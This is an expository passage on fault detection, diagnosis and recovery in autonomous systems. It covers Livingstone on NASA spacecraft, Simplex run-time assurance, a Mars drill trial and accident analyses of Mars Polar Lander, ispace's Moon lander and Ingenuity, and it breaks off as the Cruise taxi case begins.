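Being able to undo a failed repair can make a risky attempt worthwhile. Suppose a program that maintains an online service can restart everything, which takes 20 minutes and always works. It can also try a new setting, which takes 2 minutes and has a 30% chance of working. If it can undo a failed attempt in 1 minute, trying the setting first takes 2 + 0.7 × (1 + 20) = 16.7 minutes on average. If it can't undo the change and the restart then takes 30 minutes, the average is 2 + 0.7 × 30 = 23 minutes, and the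 program should restart the service without trying the setting first. A repair that deletes customer data may be impossible to undo, and the loss estimate has to include that.

### Livingstone's search for a working configuration

A spacecraft can rarely replace a broken part, but it can often do the same job with other parts. Livingstone looks for the lowest-cost way to do this:

minimise cost(u), subject to: for every state s in S, next(s, u) satisfies the goal

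Here *u* is a set of commands, *S* is the set of states that Livingstone still rates as likely, and next(*s*, *u*) is the state that follows *s* if every part responds normally to *u*.

Williams and Nayak illustrate this with the main engines of the Saturn probe Cassini. Either of two engines can produce thrust. Latch valves can open and close repeatedly, but pyro valves can change position only once and need much more power. If the left engine overheats, the best response is to fire the two pyro valves that lead to the right engine and open the remaining latch valves. Firing extra pyro valves could also restore thrust, but the spacecraft may need those valves later.

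Livingstone finds the commands with the same conflict-directed search it uses for diagnosis, but ranks the options by cost instead of probability. In the seven simulated failures on Newmaap, the scaled-down version of Cassini, it checked 4 to 20 sets of commands and took 1.6 to 6.1 seconds.

Because the commands have to work in every state in S, Livingstone can sometimes recover without narrowing the possibilities to one diagnosis. If it can't tell whether the left engine or a valve feeding it has failed, switching to the right engine works in either case. But the rule ignores how probable each state is. It would reject a set of commands that uses few resources and works in all but one unlikely state, even if the alternative wasted an irreplaceable valve. The expected-loss rule would weigh that waste against the small chance of failure.

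Livingstone also searches only for commands that reach the goal in the next state. This keeps the search short, but it means Livingstone can't find a recovery that requires an intermediate step, such as warming up a unit before using it. A companion program breaks larger tasks into steps and arranges for a new plan if the spacecraft can't reach a goal.

### Simplex: handing control to a simpler program

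A moving vehicle may not have several seconds to search for a response. The *Simplex architecture* prepares one in advance. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the vehicle. A simpler trusted controller stands by, and a decision module switches to it before the vehicle reaches a state from which it cannot recover.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. The module therefore needs a description of the *recovery region*, the set of states from which the trusted controller can always keep the vehicle safe. *Certified Control* (2021) describes Simplex as switching at the edge of this region.

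The module has to switch slightly earlier because it checks only at intervals. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks the region by the most that the state can change between checks. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, and its trusted controller only brakes, it needs about 39 m to stop, including the half-second delay. If the module checks ten times a second, the car can travel 2 m between checks, so the module should switch when a stationary obstacle is about 41 m away.

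The guarantee holds whatever the advanced controller does, but like the proofs in earlier sections, it depends on the model. If friction is only 0.3, the car needs about 78 m to stop, and switching at 41 m is too late. Hobbs and colleagues suggest using models that include uncertainty, which would make the car switch earlier here.

Calculating the recovery region is often the hardest part. An estimate that is too large makes the system unsafe, while one that is too small makes the trusted controller take over unnecessarily. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the trusted controller with checks made while the system runs. Controllers that work well but are hard to verify, even neural networks, can then serve as the backup, but the checks must finish in time on the vehicle's own computer.

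#### Choosing among several fallbacks

A trusted controller may recover well from some states and badly from others. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give the decision module several trusted controllers to choose from. Before the system runs, they calculate recovery regions for each controller under different ranges of conditions. The module then combines the regions that apply to the current situation and can switch between controllers, for example to recover faster.

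Jäger and colleagues tested the design on a wheeled robot that follows a path, first in two kinds of simulation and then on real hardware. The advanced controller was a neural network trained to imitate demonstrations. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults. The module took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide, and its worst time of 4.13 milliseconds was less than a tenth of the time between control commands. This is good evidence that a small robot can choose among prepared fallbacks quickly enough, though following a path is a much simpler task than driving in traffic.

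### Responding before the cause is known

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It didn't need to diagnose why the pilot had stopped flying. Hobbs and colleagues use this case to introduce *run-time assurance*, the family of methods that includes Simplex.

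They also argue that because the safety mechanism makes no assumptions about how the main controller works, engineers can replace that controller without proving the mechanism safe again, and a more complex controller doesn't make the proof harder. This is a strong reason to use such a mechanism with neural networks, which are difficult to verify. However, Hobbs and colleagues say that the mechanism should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

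The argument is weaker if the fault lies outside the main controller. Worn brakes affect the trusted controller too, and a sensor that misses an obstacle can give wrong data to both controllers and the decision module. Switching controllers would not solve either problem, so the system has to identify which part has failed.

Diagnosis can also help a system avoid an unnecessarily drastic response. In *Autonomous Decision Making for Planetary Rovers Using Diagnostic and Prognostic Information*, Narasimhan, Balaban and colleagues note that a rover that stops and waits for instructions from Earth may sit idle for days. They simulated a rover with ten destinations, worth 48 points in total, and injected one of three faults shortly after it set off. Their program diagnosed the fault, predicted how it would affect the battery and motors, and revised the plan.

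| Fault | Effect | Response | Points in the new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery voltage sensor reads 0.5 V too high | None on the rover itself | Keep the plan | 48 |
| Extra current drains the battery | Battery lasts 3.83 hours instead of 4.54 | Skip two destinations | 43 |
| Friction in one motor rises tenfold | Motor overheats after 24 minutes at normal speed | Slow from 0.5 to 0.3 m/s and visit fewer destinations | 14 |

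For the motor fault, the program could also slow the bad wheel and speed up the healthy wheel on the same side. This raised the total from 14 points to 18. The program can do this only if it has identified which motor is bad and estimated roughly how bad it is.

The diagnosis was fast enough to be useful. One diagnostic program identified the sensor fault within a second but took 26 seconds to confirm the battery drain. The conditions were favourable, however, because the diagnostic models came from the same equations as the simulator. Narasimhan and colleagues also didn't test a rover that responded without a diagnosis, so the study shows what a diagnosis makes possible but not how much it gains on average.

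A system can act immediately and still diagnose the fault before choosing what to do next, if its first response doesn't rule out later ones. A rover can stop driving for a few seconds, identify the fault and then decide whether to slow down, reroute or carry on. But a pilotless aircraft about to hit the ground has to pull up before it diagnoses the fault.

### Safe driving and completing the mission

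A car can drive safely and still miss a stop it was supposed to make. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, studied such faults in a simulator. Each mission had checkpoints to visit, areas to avoid and limited fuel. They injected faults into the high-level commands, which could make the car skip a checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or waste too much fuel.

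Their monitor predicts the results of a command several steps ahead. If it predicts that the car would become unsafe or unable to complete its mission, it rejects the command and switches to a fallback that slows the car and keeps it in its lane. The table compares this monitor with five other set-ups, each tested in 108 runs. The success rates have a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points.

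| Set-up | Faults detected | Missions completed | Average fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 44% | 0 |
| Checks mission rules in the current state | 41% | 44% | 30.3 |
| Predicts driving safety only | 0% | 48% | 2.8 |
| ORCA, a collision-avoidance method | 0% | 40% | 49.6 |
| Simplex for driving safety only | 0% | 44% | 1.4 |
| Predicts driving safety and mission progress | 59% | 73% | 5.4 |

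The monitors that check only driving safety had no information about checkpoints or forbidden areas, so they detected none of these faults. The fairest comparison is with the monitor that checks mission rules in the current state. It detected many faults but often acted too late. It used almost six times as many fallbacks as the new monitor, and its car completed no more missions than a car with no monitor. The new monitor worked better when it predicted further ahead. When it predicted four steps, the car completed 72% of missions with 5.2 fallbacks per run, compared with 52% and 16.8 when it predicted only one.

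Tsai and Hariri also analysed 30 failed runs of the new monitor. The fallback had activated in all 30, and 24 of them included a driving-safety failure. So detecting a bad command is not enough if the fallback can't put the mission back on course or handle the traffic around the car. They recommend combining the monitor with stronger recovery and replanning.

### When the response does harm

#### False alarms

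Responding to a false alarm wastes time or resources even if the response works perfectly. In the earlier example, a monitor raised 59 alarms in 1,010 drives, and 9 of the alarms were correct. If the rover stops for a day after every alarm, it loses 59 days, 50 of them to false alarms. Ignoring the alarms would be far worse, losing 100 days for each failing motor. Running the conclusive 0.2-day test after each alarm and stopping only for real faults would reduce the loss to about 21 days. A detector with many false alarms can therefore still be useful if its alarms trigger a quick test instead of a long stop.

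Tsai and Hariri measured unnecessary responses by running their monitor without injected faults. It rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. The rate rose and then fell as the monitor looked further ahead, and the success rates could have come from as few as six runs per setting. These figures are therefore too uncertain for choosing a setting.

#### Fallbacks that are unsafe in context

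Whether a fallback is safe depends on the situation. Braking protects a car from an obstacle ahead but can cause a collision if a lorry is close behind. In Tsai and Hariri's analysis, 21 of the 30 failed runs involved dense traffic, where slowing down and staying in lane leaves little room to recover. The expected-loss rule can reflect this only if the loss assigned to "stop" changes with the surroundings. In Simplex, the recovery region has to account for the vehicles behind as well as the obstacle ahead.

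#### Repeated switching

Suppose the car switches to its trusted controller whenever an obstacle is less than 41 m away and switches back as soon as the distance exceeds 41 m. Near that distance, small changes or sensor noise can make it switch back and forth many times a second. Jäger and colleagues describe a similar problem in filters that correct a controller's commands near a safety limit. The rapid corrections make movement jerky and wear out the actuators.

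One remedy is to use separate thresholds, such as handing over at 41 m and returning only above 50 m. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) has the decision module return control only when the system is both safe and stable. Another remedy is a minimum time between switches, which lets the effects of one controller settle before the next takes over. The car should apply this delay only when returning to the advanced controller, since delaying the switch to the trusted one could cause a crash.

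A third approach avoids abrupt switching by blending the two controllers' commands:

u = (1 − σ) · u_advanced + σ · u_trusted

The weight σ rises from 0 to 1 as the car approaches danger. This makes the change between controllers smoother, but the blended command can be worse than either original. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, an equal blend sends the car straight into it.

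## Flight trials and practice: diagnosis aboard spacecraft

When a reading crosses a fixed limit, most spacecraft enter safe mode and leave the diagnosis to people on the ground. Between 1999 and 2006, NASA used two spacecraft and a drill built for Mars to test programs that did more of the diagnosis themselves.

### Fixed limits and safe mode

Earth Observing One (EO-1), a NASA satellite launched in 2000 to photograph the Earth's surface, had two layers of ordinary protection, which Hayden, Sweet and Shulman describe in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*. The first was a set of monitors in the main computer, most of which checked a single reading. If the battery's charge fell below 85% for three readings in a row, a monitor sent a message to the operators. If the charge was between 30% and 70%, the monitor ran stored commands that switched off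 equipment and put the satellite into safe mode.

The second layer was in the power system's own electronics, which could not switch off equipment elsewhere. If the battery voltage fell below 25.2 volts, the electronics set the recorded charge to 50%, whatever its true value, so that the main computer's monitor would respond. Hayden and colleagues warn that hidden links like this one can have severe consequences if engineers manage them badly.

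Engineers can read and check simple monitors easily, and operators can turn one off when its assumption doesn't apply. One EO-1 monitor raised an alarm if the satellite began to turn toward the Sun with its instrument covers open, because sunlight would damage the instruments. The same turn was harmless in the Earth's shadow, so operators disabled the monitor for the manoeuvre and enabled it again afterwards.

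But these monitors don't identify causes. If a shared power supply fails, many raise alarms at once, and people have to work out that a single fault caused all the alarms. The monitors also can't tell a failed part from a failed sensor. Recovery can be slow even when experts are working on it. Deep Space 1, a NASA probe that tested new technology, entered safe mode after an anomaly on 6 May 1999, and its team needed about a week to recover completely, according to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*.

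### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

That anomaly delayed a test of the Remote Agent, a set of programs that could run the spacecraft with little help. Operators normally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands, but they sent the Remote Agent goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation or running the ion engine for a certain period. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, an executive carried it out, and Livingstone used the commands and sensor readings to work out whether each step had succeeded.

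If a step failed, the executive could try another method or get a repair from Livingstone. If neither worked, it abandoned the plan, tried to put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan. The Remote Agent could use at most 45% of a 20 MHz processor, and a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection could shut it down.

#### The staged faults

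The team simulated every failure in the test scenarios, but the Remote Agent received realistic signals. The original scenarios included a failed sensor, a camera switch stuck on, a loss of communication on the data bus that connects the spacecraft's devices, and a thruster valve stuck closed.

The researchers simulated a failed camera switch to test replanning. The Remote Agent's first plan was to turn the camera off after taking pictures. When the switch failed to respond, the Remote Agent dropped that plan and made another that left the camera on. The flight team had asked the researchers not to turn the camera off, because of worries about temperature. The researchers kept the simulated fault active for the whole two-day test, which also kept the camera on.

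Nayak and colleagues list the bus and valve failures but don't describe how Livingstone diagnosed them or which repairs it chose. Their account is therefore better evidence that the system met its test objectives than that it reasoned well about each fault.

#### The software error

The two-day test began on 17 May 1999. The camera fault and the replanning went as intended. But at about seven the next morning, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not stopped the ion engine on schedule. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger. The team sent low-level commands to get more information from the program and then ended the test, having met about 70% of the objectives.

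By late afternoon the team had found the cause. Two parts of the executive ran at the same time, and the code that should have kept them from interfering with each other was missing. If events happened in an unlucky order, each part waited for a signal from the other, and neither could continue. The two parts had run together thousands of times in ground tests without getting stuck. The team had found and fixed more than 800 other bugs in six months, mostly on simple simulators, because one of the most realistic test systems allowed only 10 tests in four weeks. Nayak and colleagues consider the error a strong reason to develop formal verification for flight software.

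The researchers quickly wrote a correction, but the flight team refused to install it because it had not been tested enough. Overnight, the researchers designed a six-hour test with three simulated failures and ran it on 21 May with the uncorrected code. Partway through, supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. The Remote Agent correctly halted the engine's startup, but its estimate of the spacecraft's state no longer matched the actual state. The mismatch was harmless, and the test met the remaining objectives.

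The Remote Agent handled the staged faults, which its designers had prepared for. When real problems arose, people recovered the spacecraft from the anomaly of 6 May, when the Remote Agent wasn't running, and found the error in the executive. The missing confirmation, another real problem, left the program with a wrong estimate. The trial is good evidence that such a program can control a spacecraft and work around an expected fault, but weak evidence that it can handle unexpected ones.

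### Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One

In 2004, NASA loaded Livingstone 2 onto the EO-1 satellite. This version could track several possible diagnoses over time and revise them as readings arrived. In *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One*, Hayden, Sweet and colleagues explain that it monitored two imaging instruments and the recorder that stored their pictures. For each picture, the satellite opened the instrument covers, photographed the ground and closed the covers again, with calibration images before and after.

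On the EO-1 satellite, Livingstone 2 could only report faults. The team left out its recovery function, partly because EO-1 had few backup parts to switch to. They also left the power and attitude control systems out of its diagnosis, because Livingstone 2 works with discrete modes and these systems vary continuously.

The researchers defined 17 scenarios, two normal and 15 with one fault each. They simulated each fault by changing the telemetry that reached the program, so nothing on the satellite broke.

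#### Why it helped to keep several hypotheses

In one scenario, the sensor that detects whether an instrument cover is fully open had failed and read "not fully open" throughout. A second sensor, which detects whether the cover is fully closed, still worked.

| Command | Reading | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Open the cover | "Not fully open" | The sensor has failed, or the cover has stuck partway |
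| Close the cover | "Fully closed" | The sensor has failed |

The second reading ruled out a cover stuck partway, since a stuck cover could not have closed. If the program had settled on that diagnosis after the first command, operators might have stopped using a healthy instrument. Because the program kept both candidate diagnoses, the ordinary picture-taking sequence could provide the missing evidence without a special test.

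In another scenario, a sensor indicated that power to the cover's mechanism was still on after a command to turn it off. Either the power switch or the sensor could have failed, and no evidence arrived by the end of the scenario to rule out either one.

Livingstone 2 could also distinguish a cause from its effects. When the mechanism's power failed, the cover didn't move, but the program identified only the power supply as faulty, because its model specified that a working cover needs power to move.

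#### Slow readings

Telemetry shows the effect of a command only after a delay, so a healthy cover may still appear closed for some seconds after a command to open. To prevent false alarms, the engineers added temporary modes such as "opening", in which the model accepts any reading. When a timer runs out, the program switches to the "open" mode and starts checking again. On EO-1's slow, shared computer, these waits lasted between 8 and 40 seconds, during which the program could still diagnose other parts.

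Livingstone 2 succeeded in 16 of the 17 scenarios. Before the flight tests were complete, the team expected it to miss a fault in one instrument's data gate, because it had missed it on the ground. The satellite commanded the gate on and then off again before the telemetry for "on" arrived. By the time a reading came, the gate was off as expected, so the reading didn't reveal the fault.

#### At least 143 days in orbit

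The team then left the program running during normal operations for a total of at least 143 days, or roughly 2,100 picture-taking sessions at about 15 a day. No real fault occurred in the parts that Livingstone 2 tracked. A few other parts of the satellite had failed at other times, but the model didn't cover them.

Two of the runs produced false alarms. In one, the satellite was sending data to the ground while taking a picture, and the program received the effects of the transmission but not the commands that caused them. In the other, an overloaded processor delayed the notice of a command, so it reached the program about 0.3 seconds after the command's effect. Hayden and colleagues attribute the second error to the software that passed on the messages, which is fair, but an operator would still have received a false alarm. In their conclusion, they describe the longest run, of 55 days,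 as free of false alarms, although their results include some at the end of it.

These results suggest that false alarms were rare, at least for a small and well-understood part of the satellite. They can't show how many real faults the program would have missed, because none occurred. The trial also showed that after Livingstone 2 reported a fault, it normally kept reporting it until someone shut the program down, even if the part had recovered, so it couldn't reliably confirm recovery.

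### Drilling in the Arctic

A drill runs into real trouble much more often than a satellite does. *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis System for NASA Mars Subsurface Drill Prototype* (Balaban, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2007) reports on trials at Haughton Crater in the Canadian Arctic, where the frozen ground resembles that of Mars. A drill for Mars must run on less than 150 watts and can't use fluid to flush out the cuttings, so it gets stuck easily.

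The ground in the crater changed from frozen soil to ice to broken rock, which caused the same difficulty that Dearden and Clancy described for rovers on hills. To address this, the first diagnostic model, tested in 2005, estimated whether the ground was soft, medium or hard. It then predicted the torque (turning force) at the bit and attributed the rest of the measured torque to the auger, the long screw that carries cuttings upward.

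In the laboratory, this model classified the material correctly about 40% of the time and detected about half of the faults, with a false alarm rate of about 25%. In the Arctic, torque varied so much that estimates of hardness were unreliable. The amount of torque was also a poor guide to choosing the right recovery.

For 2006, the researchers rebuilt the model around the symptoms of each problem. The table gives five of the six.

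| Problem | Signs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Cuttings choke the auger | Torque rises at both auger and bit | Raise the drill slowly and reverse it |
| The auger rubs against something along its length | Torque rises at the auger and falls at the bit | Raise the drill while turning it fast |
| The bit jams against a rock | The auger can't turn, though its torque isn't high | Press less hard, then raise and reverse |
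| The material is too hard | Little progress despite strong downward force | Press harder, or change the bit |
| The auger screws itself into the ground | A strong pull on the drill | Stop, reverse and raise |

Balaban and colleagues call all of these conditions faults, although hard rock is a feature of the ground and not a defect in the drill. Recognising the right row of the table matters more for choosing a response than this distinction does.

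In the 2006 field trial, the model-based program identified about 85% of the problems, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. Two other programs ran beside it, one comparing readings with fixed thresholds and the other using a neural network to classify the drill's vibrations. An executive program combined the three results and carried out the recovery. Together, the three diagnostic programs detected nearly all the problems, with a false alarm rate in the low single digits. The drill worked for 44 hours, reached a depth of 3.2 metres and ran for up to four hours without supervision, although people still changed the bits and added drill sections by hand.

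Nobody staged these problems, so the trial is better evidence about real ones than either spacecraft experiment is. But the percentages are approximate, and Balaban and colleagues don't report how many problems they are based on. The team had added a sensor for torque at the bit, so the improvement over 2005 did not come from the new model alone. They also had a year of data from the same crater, which the first drill on Mars would not have.

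### Why spacecraft projects did not adopt it

James Kurien and María Dolores R-Moreno helped fly both versions of Livingstone and later asked why it had seen so little further use. In *Costs and Benefits of Model-based Diagnosis* (2008), they compared the approach with traditional ways of making spacecraft robust. In *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft* (2010), they reported that no spacecraft project had adopted Livingstone for operations or flown it in further experiments. As far as they knew, no project had adopted any other model-based diagnostic program either.

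Kurien and R-Moreno proposed a way to estimate the value of an on-board diagnosis program. Engineers take a mission that has already flown and work out the most that a perfect on-board system could have added. They then consider everything that has to go right for a real system to provide that value. Kurien and R-Moreno applied this method to the Mars Exploration Rovers and identified specific assumptions that had made their own expectations wrong.

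Onboard diagnosis can save disappointingly little time, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a 1,000-day rover mission loses 20 days to anomalies. A perfect system that repaired everything immediately would recover all 20 days, or 2% of the mission. But suppose half of the lost time came from parts that the model covers, the program diagnoses 80% of those cases correctly, and the rover can repair half of what it diagnoses. The gain falls to 20 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4 days. False alarms would reduce it further, and the project would still have to pay for building and testing the model.

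On-board diagnosis must be compared with safe mode, which already protects the spacecraft in many emergencies. If safe mode works, on-board diagnosis saves time but doesn't save the mission. The trials illustrate how each step in the process can fail.

| For diagnosis to add value | What happened in the trials |
|---|---|
| A fault must occur in a part that the model covers | None did in 143 days on EO-1 |
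| The sensors must be able to separate the causes | On EO-1, a failed power switch and a failed sensor looked the same |
| The diagnostic software must keep working | An error in the executive stopped the Remote Agent's plan |
| The machine must have a repair or workaround | EO-1 had few backup parts |
| Operators must trust the program to act | The Deep Space 1 team allowed it, but kept a command to shut it down |
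| Acting before people can reply must be worth something | The drill could get into worse trouble while it waited |

Engineers designed past missions around help from the ground, so they avoided activities that needed quick decisions far from Earth. Estimates based on those missions can therefore show how much time diagnosis would have saved, but not what a team might have attempted if its rover could handle problems without that help.

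### Long delays and short deadlines

Balaban and colleagues argue for on-board diagnosis when waiting would make a problem worse. They acknowledge that rovers and landers of the time relied mainly on people on the ground, but argue that this may not work for a drill, because a small delay can turn a minor problem into a serious one. A message to Mars and its reply together take about 6 to 44 minutes. Infrequent contact also causes delays, even near Earth. EO-1, which orbited the Earth, had contacts of only about 10 minutes, with about three hours between them.

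A short deadline doesn't always require a diagnosis, as the F-16's automatic recovery showed. The drill does need one, because it should press less hard if the bit has jammed but harder if the rock is hard.

If the drill can stop safely, it can wait for instructions, and onboard diagnosis again only saves time. The argument for onboard diagnosis is therefore strongest when stopping isn't safe, the machine must act before a reply can arrive, and different causes need different actions. On a long mission with frequent stops, the time saved may be enough to justify it.

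Research for such missions continues, including the work on Mini-ME by Gomez and colleagues at MIT and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

### What developers reported

The survey in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* gives a rough picture of practice beyond these trials. The paper appeared in 2025, but the survey ran from April to June 2019. Space was the most common field, with 40% of respondents, followed by aviation with 16%.

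The 34 people who answered the questions about monitoring chose range checks most often. Checking that a command had its intended result came third, with 16% of the answers. When a component broke a rule or made an error, the most common response was to notify a human operator, with 30% of the answers. Handing control to the operator accounted for 20%, autonomous action for 16%, and adapting the mission autonomously for 14%. This is consistent with EO-1, where simple limits triggered the alarms and people did most of the diagnosis.

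The percentages are probably shares of all answers, not of people, because people could choose several options and the figures for responses still add up to about 100%. So the share of developers who notify an operator could be well above 30%.

The sample is also too small for a firm ranking. Even if the 34 respondents had been chosen at random, a figure of 30% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, more than the gap between the first two responses. The respondents were volunteers, and only about a quarter of the 129 people who began the survey answered these questions. The answers also predate the spread of language-model agents and learned robot policies. In 2019, machine learning made up only 12% of the methods respondents reported using in their autonomous components.

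## Accident investigations: what went wrong in the field

The four accidents described here involved a Mars lander, a Moon lander, a Mars helicopter and a driverless taxi. They were unplanned, unlike most of the faults in the spacecraft trials, which engineers chose in advance. In each accident, the machine had to act before a person could help.

### Mars Polar Lander: a touchdown that hadn't happened

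Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It stopped transmitting as planned before it entered the atmosphere, and nobody heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a review board. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) presents the board's findings.

The lander had to shut off its descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, or it might tip over. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact. The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute, and the movement usually caused a brief false signal in the sensors.

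The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. This was too short a check to filter out false signals, because a signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produces two positive readings, and one of 10 to 20 milliseconds sometimes does. When engineers unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber, at least one leg produced a false signal of 25 milliseconds or more each time.

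According to the JPL board, the landing probably went wrong as follows:

1. The legs unfolded, and the software recorded a touchdown for at least one of them.
2. The sensor returned to normal, but the software kept the recorded touchdown.
3. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software checked whether any sensor was stuck on. The sensor now gave a correct reading, so it passed.
4. The software began to act on touchdown signals. It found a recorded touchdown from a sensor that had passed the check, and it shut off the engines.

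The lander was falling at about 13 metres per second at that point and would have hit the ground at about 22, instead of the planned 2.4.

Detection failed because the software reported a touchdown that hadn't happened. The sensor check couldn't correct the error because it used the sensor's current reading, while the decision to shut off the engines relied on an old one. Engineers had tested the software with a sensor permanently stuck on. It handled that fault correctly, which gave them some confidence in the design, but they never tested a signal that came and went. For the next lander, engineers fixed the error with one line of code that clears the recorded touchdown.

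#### How the error got through

Under the mission's requirements, the software could not use the touchdown sensors until the lander was 12 metres above the ground, a figure that engineers later changed to 40. The rule was meant to protect against false signals but was written without mentioning them, and engineers left it out of the separate software requirements. Another rule, based on problems in earlier missions, was to start reading the sensors early so that the processor's workload would stay constant.

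The project also missed several chances to find the problem. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code without considering that result, and the engineer responsible for the sensors didn't attend. In June 1998, a team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a wiring error kept the sensor signals from reaching the software. Technicians corrected the wiring and checked the sensors by pushing on the feet by hand, but they didn't unfold the legs again.

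An engineer discovered the error while testing the next lander. He pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early, released it, and was surprised when the engines later shut off too soon.

#### How certain the board was

The board wrote that there was "little doubt" about the probable cause, but it had no flight data to confirm it. Of the 33 possible causes it considered, it couldn't exclude seven on the available evidence. Besides the probable cause, these included ground too steep or rough to land on, loss of control during the descent, and a parachute that settled over the lander.

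The tests strongly suggest that at least one leg produced a false signal that the software accepted, and the board considered this almost certain. But the signal would have destroyed the lander only if everything else had worked until it reached 40 metres. Nobody can check that because, to save money, the project had decided not to transmit data during the descent. The board found this decision justifiable for a single mission but not for a programme that planned to land on Mars again.

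### ispace's Moon lander: a correct reading rejected

On 26 April 2023, the first lander built by the Japanese company ispace slowed to less than one metre per second in an upright position, as it should have done just before landing. However, it was still about 5 kilometres above the Moon, although its software estimated its altitude as zero. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then probably fell to the surface.

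ispace (2023) published its explanation a month later. On its way to the landing site, the lander passed over a cliff about 3 kilometres high at the rim of a crater. The ground dropped away, so the measured altitude rose sharply. The software compared the measurement with its own estimate, found a larger gap than it was designed to accept, and attributed the gap to a faulty sensor. It ignored the sensor's altitude readings from then on. Jatan Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, a newsletter on lunar exploration, reports from the company's briefing that the laser rangefinder had measured the change correctly.

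The software correctly detected a gap between the measurement and the estimate but misdiagnosed its cause. Such a gap can mean that any of three assumptions is false: that the sensor works, that the estimate is right or that the ground is at the expected position. In de Kleer and Williams's terms, all three belong to the conflict, but ispace's software could attribute the gap only to the sensor.

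It also made the diagnosis permanent. On the EO-1 satellite, Livingstone 2 kept two explanations for an odd reading until later evidence ruled one out. The lander could have stopped using the rangefinder for control but kept comparing its readings with the estimated altitude. Over the crater floor, a working rangefinder's readings should have fallen at about the expected rate and differed from the estimate by a roughly constant amount. A broken rangefinder would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The lander also kept descending after its estimated altitude had reached zero, which was another sign that the estimate was wrong.

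ispace changed the landing site after the main design review in February 2021, and its simulations didn't adequately cover the terrain on the new route. Engineers could have compared the filter's limit with a map of that route before launch, without needing a monitor on board. The company describes its explanation as the most likely one. Its statement doesn't explain how a 3-kilometre cliff led to a 5-kilometre error.

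Mars Polar Lander's software accepted a false signal, while ispace's rejected a true one, so a stricter filter would have helped the first lander but made the second more likely to fail. The JPL board had also found a weakness in Mars Polar Lander much like the one in ispace's software. If the radar's velocity reading disagreed with the lander's own estimate, the software could wrongly reject the radar data and try to land without them, which the board thought extremely unlikely to succeed.

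### Ingenuity: an emergency landing that needed the missing data

Ingenuity was a small helicopter that NASA sent to Mars for up to five test flights. It made 72 in almost three years. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), engineers designed its navigation system for flat ground with plenty of texture, such as pebbles. The software estimated the helicopter's motion by tracking how features on the ground moved between images from a downward-facing camera.

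By late 2023, the helicopter had reached an area of steep, smooth sand ripples. On Flight 70, on 22 December, it crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless ground it had flown over, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). The team's chief engineer said at a briefing covered by SpaceNews that the navigation system was starting to have trouble on that flight, though no more than on some earlier ones. On Flight 71, the problem triggered an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down while moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the speed it was designed for, but it appeared undamaged.

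Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short hop to help the team locate the helicopter. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. The helicopter again landed at high sideways speed, this time probably on the slope of a ripple, and all four rotor blades broke.

On Flight 71, the software detected the problem and started a prepared response. But a safe landing requires an accurate estimate of sideways speed, which the helicopter could no longer measure. As with the worn brakes in the discussion of Simplex, a fallback gives little protection if it depends on whatever has failed. Once Ingenuity was above the ripples, it had no good option because it had to land somewhere. A better response would have needed another way to measure speed or a route that avoided the sand.

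When choosing that route, the team looked for smooth, flat areas where the helicopter could land with little risk of damage, according to a NASA mission blog. But smooth ground may also give the camera less to track.

The investigators are more certain about the navigation problem than about how the blades broke. They now think the hard landing tilted the helicopter so quickly that the blades bent beyond their limit and snapped, though they first suspected that the blades had hit the ground. Fatigue or unnoticed damage from Flight 71 could instead have broken the blades just before touchdown. Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, said that several scenarios fit the data and that the team considers one the most likely.

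### Cruise: pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes of what its car did next.

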